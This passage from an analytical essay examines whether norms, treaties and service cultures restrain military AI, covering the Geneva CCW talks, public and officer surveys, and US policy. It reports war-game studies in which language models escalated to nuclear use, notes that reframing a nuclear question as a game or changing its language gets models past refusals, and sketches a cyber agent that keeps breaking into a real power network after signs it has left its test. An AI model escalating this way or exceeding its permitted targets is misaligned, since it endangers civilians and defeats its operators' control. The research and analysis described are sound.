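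The table omits the rule that a person must decide on a nuclear launch because this rule hardly needs reciprocity. A breach would be invisible, but a government normally gains almost nothing by handing the decision to software, so T is no larger than R and even a very small chance of detection would be enough to sustain restraint. This could change for a government that feared a first strike would kill its leaders before they could give an order. It might then see a large gain in automating retaliation, and its enemies could not check whether it had done so.

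## Would norms restrain military AI?

A norm can restrain an army even when nobody would catch it breaking a limit. An officer who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill will refuse to let one do so, whether or not the enemy can read its code. Norms might therefore work where reciprocity fails. The norm most governments invoke for military AI is human control.

### Human control and "no gas"

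"No gas" was a good focal point because an army either fired gas shells or it didn't. Human control, however, comes in degrees. In an attack on a truck, a pilot may fly the drone all the way, or mark the truck and let software fly the last stretch. The pilot may instead approve a truck that the software has found, have ten seconds to cancel the software's choice, or only send the drone to an area where all the trucks are expected to belong to the enemy. Each arrangement leaves the pilot a little less to decide than the one before, and none is an obvious place to stop.

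A ban on every weapon that picks its own target would be as simple as "no gas", but it would come too late. Warships have carried automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles for decades, and some sea mines explode when their sensors detect a passing ship. Few people objected to the guns, which target missiles and have only seconds to fire. Any rule now has to separate acceptable from unacceptable autonomy, a problem the ban on gas faced only in the marginal case of tear gas.

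Norms also depend on shame, and it is hard to shame a government without evidence. Gas leaves recognisable injuries, but a drone attack seldom shows who or what chose the target, so outsiders have to rely on leaks, such as the Israeli officers' account of Lavender.

Governments and manufacturers seem to think they must claim human control. When reports said that machines had chosen targets, the Israeli army and the maker of the Kargu-2 both insisted that people made the decisions, and neither defended letting a machine choose. Like Iraq's denials about gas, these replies suggest that the accused expected condemnation. But an army can satisfy this norm very easily, because if an officer approves each target after twenty seconds, it can truthfully say that a human decided.

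### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for 13 years, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty by 2026, but by September of that year governments had only the expert group's agreed list of "elements" for a future document.

The fullest account of what followed is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the conference papers. Under the September elements, responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine, and armies should guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. The Red Cross objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war and agreed on no specific prohibitions. The experts had left out a ban on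 autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although many countries supported it.

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so all the opponents except North Korea, which is not a member, can still block a treaty there.

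The CCW's members met for a review conference on 16 November. American diplomats had already argued for a non-binding document, which they said governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. They also said that autonomy, properly used, can make war safer for civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. They proposed finishing a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft of a binding protocol that year.

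Russia resisted more openly. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted an agenda. Rauf also said that negotiators dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It has since described unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly, as ones that have several features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can endorse this version of the norm and give up almost nothing.

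European governments disagreed about how to regulate autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland pressed for a quick treaty, and Russia and Belarus opposed one. France and Germany have supported a ban on weapons that operate entirely outside human control, with rules for the others. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones, and to restrict the rest.

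A ban on machines that target people comes closest of all these proposals to "no gas". It is short, people can understand it without knowing how the software works, and it would let armies keep interceptors and anti-tank drones. But trucks and tanks have people in them, so an army could claim that almost any attack on soldiers was aimed at their vehicles.

By the middle of the conference, 98 countries supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. After talks through the night, the members agreed on 21 November to tell the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They avoided the word "negotiate". The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will recommend in their 2028 report whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

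The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots complained of a watered-down mandate (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026), and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The experts, who previously had to agree only on elements, must now write the document itself. But the disagreement over legal force has only been postponed to 2028, when any member can still block a treaty.

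Rauf thinks the treaty's supporters are increasingly prepared to negotiate in another forum, as governments did with mines and cluster munitions. They could probably agree on a clearer rule that way, but without several of the countries that make and use these weapons. Japan shared this concern in 2024, when it asked for "effective rules" rather than binding ones and wanted every country with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 raises a concern that is more about reciprocity than morality, pointing out that a protocol would bind Japan but not neighbours that stayed out. Russia, North Korea and China all declined to support the October resolution.

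### How strong the norm is

Legro's three measures, devised for the rules of the 1930s, give a rough idea of how strong the norm of human control is. The table uses them to compare it with the ban on gas at the start of the Second World War. The scores are judgements, and the last row adds a measure Legro left out, how easy a rule is to obey.

| Measure | Ban on gas, 1939 | Human control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
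| Specificity | High: any gas shell broke it | Low: how much control is enough depends on the context |
| Durability | Medium: 40 years old, but badly broken in 1915–1918 and in Ethiopia | Low: 13 years of talks, and no treaty in force |
| Concordance | Medium: most powers had ratified, but not the United States or Japan | Medium: wide support, but not from several leading military powers |
| Ease of obeying | High: leave the shells in store | Low when jamming cuts the link to the pilot |

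Concordance is the hardest to score. About 92 per cent of the countries that voted in October supported the resolution, but support seems to be falling among the countries best able to build autonomous weapons. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a similar General Assembly resolution in December 2024. The United States and Israel have since joined them.

Durability could get a higher score if we counted the much older expectation that soldiers answer for what they do, which all sides in Geneva accept, including the United States. But that expectation is too general to establish whether a pilot must mark each truck, so counting it would lower the score for specificity.

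Legro's measures wrongly ranked which norms would hold in 1939, and how easy a norm is to obey may matter more. To keep a human in control, a drone crew facing heavy jamming has to give up the attack, much as a submarine captain had to surface to obey the rules on sinking merchant ships. The norm is hardest to obey in the conditions that made armies want autonomy.

### Surveys on "killer robots"

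Campaigners often say that the public already rejects autonomous weapons. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries, published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed their use and 21 per cent supported it. In Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 55 per cent were against and 26 per cent were in favour. But neither survey gave people a reason to want the weapons, such as an enemy who already had them.

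Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, reported two experiments in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) in which different groups of Americans read about different circumstances. People were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Support also depended on what the weapons could do for American forces, so Horowitz concluded that opposition varies with the context.

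Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later asked Americans to choose between a drone with a remote pilot and one that selected its own targets, and varied the risk that each would hit the wrong people. Respondents strongly preferred the piloted drone when the risks were equal. The preference weakened when the autonomous drone was less likely to hit the wrong people, though some respondents still wanted a human to decide.

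Opposition to autonomous weapons therefore weakens but does not disappear when the weapon works better or the enemy has it. *Atomic Aversion* found much the same for nuclear weapons, which governments have nevertheless not used in war since 1945. The effect of the enemy having the weapon stands out in Horowitz's results. Many people seem to feel bound by this norm only until others break it, much like states that joined the Geneva Protocol with reservations. If so, false reports that an enemy uses autonomous weapons could weaken the norm as much as true ones.

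These experiments came before AI-guided drones were common in Ukraine. Since then, people may have grown used to such drones, as they did to the bombing of cities, or seeing them used may have made people dislike them more.

### Human decisions on nuclear use

Under a narrower norm, people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decision. On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Peru, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two governments had said this together.

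The statement was short and included no definitions or checks. The following month, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that a president's nuclear orders require deliberate human action. In 2025, however, the United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command. Their votes suggest that they are more willing to state the norm themselves than to let others turn it into an obligation. The votes do not show that either country wants automatic launch, since nuclear powers often resist outside advice on how to run their arsenals.

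The nuclear norm is more specific than human control in general, because it concerns one decision that a few people would make. Governments also followed it before they put it in writing, since none is known to have given a machine the authority to launch. But the norm still allows software a large role. Software could detect the attack, estimate its size and rank the possible replies without breaching the statement made in Peru, even though a president with a few minutes to choose might have little to add.

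It is also hard to credit the norm with much restraint as long as governments gain almost nothing by breaking it. The Soviet Union in the 1980s is a better test, because its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a reply. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system for retaliating but built a semi-automatic one, Perimeter, which left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet leaders may have thought it wrong to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. They may also have feared a malfunction, and the design fits both motives.

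A government might even have a reason to break this norm openly. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz suggest automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a suicidal reply, but would have less reason to doubt that an automated system would launch one. Most governments that break a norm try to hide it, but this government would have to disclose the automation for the threat to work.

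### Whether AI advisers share human taboos

Even if a rule requires people to make the decisions, they can still ask a language model what to do. If the model has no equivalent of the nuclear taboo, its advice could fail to reflect a norm that restrains the leader.

Researchers have tested this by letting models play governments in war games. In a 2024 experiment described by Fujimoto and Benz, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, using copies of the same model to run eight imaginary countries. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Its output once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Max Lamparth and colleagues put people and models through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than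 national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a larger simulation of nuclear crises with three newer models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Every turn, each announced an intention and separately chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, to imitate accidents.

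The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its 14 appearances. A model's game against its own copy counts as two appearances. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic weapons are aimed at the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
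| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Both of its all-out wars came from the simulated accidents, though it had already chosen an extreme action in each case. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. Both sides made at least nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of the games, but that figure does not measure how often either side used nuclear weapons.

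GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without one. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but no model in any game chose any of the eight concessions available, even the smallest.

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not hold these models back, which is fair if the taboo means never using a nuclear weapon. But in the games, Claude never went to all-out war, and GPT-5.2 often described its strikes as confined to military targets. These limits resemble those set by the belief, described by Goddard and Larkin, that nuclear weapons are wrong because they kill so many civilians. That belief leaves room for a small strike on an isolated target.

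Such games are poor evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. No people played the leaders in Payne's game, so the results cannot show that people would have done better in the same scenarios. The American officials in Pauly's records of Cold War games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but they played different games, in front of colleagues. Payne accepts that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. There were only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three that played. Above all, the models were playing to win a contest in which nobody could die, and the explanations they wrote may not reveal what produced their choices.

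The way researchers ask a model about using nuclear weapons can change its answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers present the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models they tested take part. In the game, two countries compete for an imaginary resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. Launching destroys the other country and wins the game, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain restraint. The researchers fix the first nine rounds and vary only the language in which the model makes its last move. The paper's full title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to strike.

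If a model's restraint depends on the language or on whether someone calls the problem a game, an army cannot rely on it as it might rely on an officer's convictions. But this also means developers and users can change the model's restraint. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to the design of an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation. An army could probably get either a cautious or an aggressive adviser, whichever it wanted.

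Advice from AI models could weaken the nuclear taboo even if no model ever recommended a nuclear strike. The taboo was strong in 1991 partly because senior officials hardly raised the subject of using nuclear weapons, and Powell did not even want to think about it. A planning model asked for every option will list a small nuclear strike beside a blockade and an air raid, and somebody will then have to explain why it should be rejected.

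## Would armed forces' own culture restrain military AI?

A planning model may list a small nuclear strike as an option, but an officer has to decide what to do with the list, and officers learn their trade in a particular service. In Legro's theory, services press to use the weapons that suit their way of fighting and find reasons to do without the rest. If so, they would restrain AI wherever it threatens officers' command, skill or status, and press to lift limits wherever it would help them do more of what they already do.

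### How the American services chose their drones

The United States has bought weapons without crews for well over a century, beginning with mines and torpedoes. In their book and podcast *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald ask why it bought some kinds and neglected others. Their question came from interviews with troops who called in air strikes during the wars after 2001. A group of Marines said they distrusted remotely piloted aircraft when the enemy was so close that a strike might hit their own side, though one of them added that "unmanned is inevitable" even if they might not like it.

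Schneider and Macdonald reject the idea that the rise of drones was inevitable. Better technology and bigger budgets made drones possible, but they don't explain why the United States preferred remotely piloted aircraft to long-range missiles, or why it improved its mines so little. Schneider and Macdonald put more weight on the beliefs that military technology advances in leaps and rewards whoever moves first, and that the American public will not tolerate casualties, so machines should take soldiers' places. Each service then favoured the weapons that fitted its idea of itself.

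Pilots run the Air Force, yet it led the adoption of aircraft without pilots on board. *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, as summarised in Wes Hutto's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, attributes this to the Air Force's insecurity about its standing as an independent service. It therefore took over as many drone missions as it could and chose aircraft that could do some of its traditional work. The threat to pilots' status was not enough to make the Air Force refuse the weapon, because losing the mission to another service would have been worse.

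Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, shows how an air commander can welcome autonomy that leaves pilots in charge. Deptula, who ran the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998–1999, describes autonomous aircraft that would fly with crewed fighters and bombers and make up for a fleet that has shrunk for thirty years. He opposes a ban and expects, perhaps rightly, that better target recognition will spare civilians.

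Hutto is not convinced that the book identifies who was in control, because its champions of particular weapons succeeded only when a war happened to suit them. In a review for the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence (2026), Robert Coventry objects that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator drone. The agency had no corps of pilots to protect, so its early start could mean that culture had held the Air Force back, but it could also mean that the CIA needed the aircraft sooner.

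A service's existing habits may affect its use of AI as much as its pride does. Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI succeeds in business because companies have plentiful data, stable rules and many chances to practise, all of which are scarce in war. He expects armed forces that adopt AI to make their procedures more standardised. Missile-defence crews already follow fixed procedures against a few types of target, so AI should suit them better than it suits an infantry patrol.

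### What officers and cadets trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI system in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's task, how independently it operated, how many civilians it killed and who regulated it. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which seems to describe the same survey, mentions nearly 100 usable responses and warns that the officers were not a representative sample.

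On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. They also trusted manually operated systems less than shared ones. Raising civilian deaths from the lowest number to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, while moving from shared control to full autonomy reduced it by only 0.09. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but average trust in even fully autonomous systems was above the midpoint of the scale.

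Regulation increased the officers' trust, but whether China or an ally also had the technology made no difference. In Horowitz's surveys, by contrast, Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if others were doing so. These findings may differ less than they seem to, because Lushenko defines trust as a willingness to use a technology based on the expectation that it will work reliably. A weapon is no more reliable because another country has it, but an officer who distrusts it could still want it for fear of falling behind.

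*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university responded to advice from AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was wrong about half the time. Participants could then change their answer.

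The researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8 per cent of the time in the easier rounds, compared with 18 per cent for the others. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, while the other group hardly took testing into account. West Point teaches its students about AI, which may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the practice task. The estimate adjusts for practice scores, though perhaps not for everything that made the cadets better.

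The researchers also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of their trials and the other group in 45 per cent. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of distrust, because the AI was right in only about half the trials and almost everyone would have had to reject its correct advice to produce them. They probably include people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

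Caution of this kind could make an officer check a target that software proposes. But it depends on how accurate the officer thinks the software is, so it should fade as the software improves, unlike a cultural belief that people ought to choose targets. Distrust can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* overruled a combat system that had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and shot the airliner down. They add that well-trained officers are little protection if they are ordered to trust an algorithm more than they should.

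### Services built around drones

In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. The Royal Air Force is an uncomfortable precedent, because between the world wars it defended its independence partly by claiming that bombers could win a war. A drone branch has similar reasons to advertise its successes and oppose limits on drones.

The parallel is weaker for autonomy than for drones in general. A drone branch owes much of its prestige to skilled pilots, and software that finds its own targets makes them less necessary. Vasyl, the Ukrainian drone commander who wanted AI only to guide munitions to coordinates people had chosen, may have been defending his trade as well as a principle. A drone branch could oppose any restriction on drones and still prefer that people choose the targets. Ukraine's would probably give up that preference if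 it ran short of pilots, because the country is fighting for its survival.

The United States is planning an organisation with less reason to protect pilots. In the summer of 2026 Hegseth ordered a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). That autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Hoover Institution, which produces Schneider and Macdonald's podcast, notes that change in the American drone arsenal now comes from the top and from outside investors. Officers in the older services may therefore have less power to slow AI down than they had with earlier weapons. If the new command controls promotions and money, its officers' careers will also depend on autonomy.

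There is very little public evidence of what Chinese and Russian officers believe. Legro had manuals, exercises and letters for Britain and Germany, but the Chinese and Russian equivalents are mostly secret. Mishra and colleagues note that China's leaders have made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, part of their plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. In 2025 Mishra and colleagues found no formal Chinese principles for military AI, although China had told the United Nations in 2022 that such AI should be safe and controllable. These are political leaders' aims, and officers may not share them. A ruling party that insists on controlling its army might refuse to let machines decide, or it might trust machines more than its generals. By taking apart Russian drones, investigators have learned what Russia can build, but little about how its officers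 think they should fight.

### The American directive

Written rules can turn an officer's doubts into a reason to stop a project. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, which Deptula quotes, requires that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. It also keeps the older requirement that the people who authorise or operate such weapons take appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

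The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most new ones twice, before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each target. A commander who weighs the risks and then sends a weapon to search an area may have exercised enough judgment to satisfy it. The directive is also an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without the agreement of Congress or other countries.

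On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. One purpose of the update was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgment. While the update was pending, Tan wrote in favour of tighter definitions but no wholesale change.

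An annual review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it could also stop them from becoming habits. The services Legro studied held their beliefs because officers had learned them as cadets and enforced them as commanders. A rule that may change every year has little chance of lasting from an officer's training to command.

### Restraint by the supplier

Armies buy language models from companies that also sell them to the public, and those companies can attach conditions. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced an "AI-first" agenda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes for contractors. One new policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons.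 In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

The Pentagon's position is somewhat persuasive. A commander cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might withhold during a war, and an elected government has more right than a company to decide how the country fights. But "any lawful use" is a loose limit on autonomous weapons, because neither American law nor any treaty in force bans them as a class. The company that trained a model may also know more than its customer about where the model fails.

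AI suppliers are a weak source of lasting restraint. Mishra and colleagues note that Google, Meta and OpenAI once barred military use of their models and later dropped the restriction. If one company refuses, the Pentagon can turn to another. Trump's June order also called for adapting open-source AI, and a developer that has released a model for anyone to run cannot switch it off. In China, the law requires companies to cooperate with state security agencies on request, so a Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse.

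Anthropic's two safeguards also left out much of what armies already do with AI. Claude was part of Maven in the war with Iran, which began during the dispute. Because people approved the strikes, however quickly, that work did not count as use in a fully autonomous weapon.

### A ferry in the strait

Suppose Norland and Sudland are at war but have agreed to spare each other's civilian ships. Norland patrols the strait between them with forty autonomous boats authorized to attack only warships. One night, though nobody in Norland wanted it to happen, one of the boats sinks a Sudland ferry and ninety people drown.

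The likelihood of such an accident depends partly on which service ran the boats. Suppose first that they belong to a special corps, whose officers have built their plans and careers on them. The corps hates letting a warship slip through, so it accepts software that mistakes one civilian ship in 10,000 for a warship. If 300 civilian ships cross the strait each day, 27,000 will cross in ninety days. Treating each crossing as a separate risk, the chance of at least one such mistake is

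1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^27,000,

or about 93 per cent. Now suppose the boats belong to a navy that prefers crewed frigates and never wanted to depend on them. It chooses a more cautious setting, with one mistake in 100,000, and accepts that more warships will escape. Its chance of a mistake over the same ninety days is about 24 per cent.

The services would also react differently afterwards. All forty boats run the same software, so if the corps admits a fault, it has to take its whole fleet out of the strait. When a German submarine sank the *Athenia*, by contrast, the German navy could have blamed one captain and kept its other submarines at sea. The corps therefore has a strong motive to suggest that the ferry was carrying troops or that Sudland had interfered with the boat's sensors. The frigate navy can withdraw the boats, publish what happened and apologise without losing much, and some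 of its officers may even welcome the incident as proof that a ship needs a crew.

Sudland's response depends on its armed services. If its air force has long wanted to bomb Norland's ports, it will call the sinking deliberate and offer ministers a plan, much as the RAF had one ready when stray bombs fell on London. A service with no such plan can more easily believe the sinking was an accident. The danger is greatest if the Norland corps will not admit a fault to a Sudland air force that already prefers to think the attack was deliberate.

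The boat's records might show that no person ordered the attack, which would be better evidence than a captain's word. But Sudland would have to believe the records were genuine. A government that wanted to sink ferries could blame its software, just as German naval staff in 1939 proposed that captains log deliberate attacks as mistakes. Norland could let Sudland's experts examine the software, but they would then learn how to hide warships from it.

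### Cyber agents that stray

An AI system could also cross a limit in peacetime, without any weapon being fired. Suppose a cyber command is testing an agent on a copy of a rival's network and doesn't realize that someone has left the test connected to the internet. The command has told the agent that everything it encounters is simulated. The agent breaks into a real power company's network and carries on despite signs that this is not a simulation.

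The faulty connection would be an example of what Clausewitz called friction, but the agent's training could determine whether it stopped or carried on. Legro argues that training played a similar role in the sinking of the *Athenia*.

A service's culture would influence that training. A cyber command that judges its agents mainly by how many networks they get into will probably get agents that carry on when the evidence is doubtful. One that also penalizes them for going outside the permitted targets should get more cautious agents, though it may miss some real opportunities.

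The aftermath would be harder to manage in a crisis. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may not learn for weeks whether anyone sent it there, and the commanders on the other side may not know either. Other copies of the agent could repeat the intrusion before any officer had heard of the first. Even an armed service that wanted to play down the incident, as the German army did with gas in 1939, would have little time to do so.
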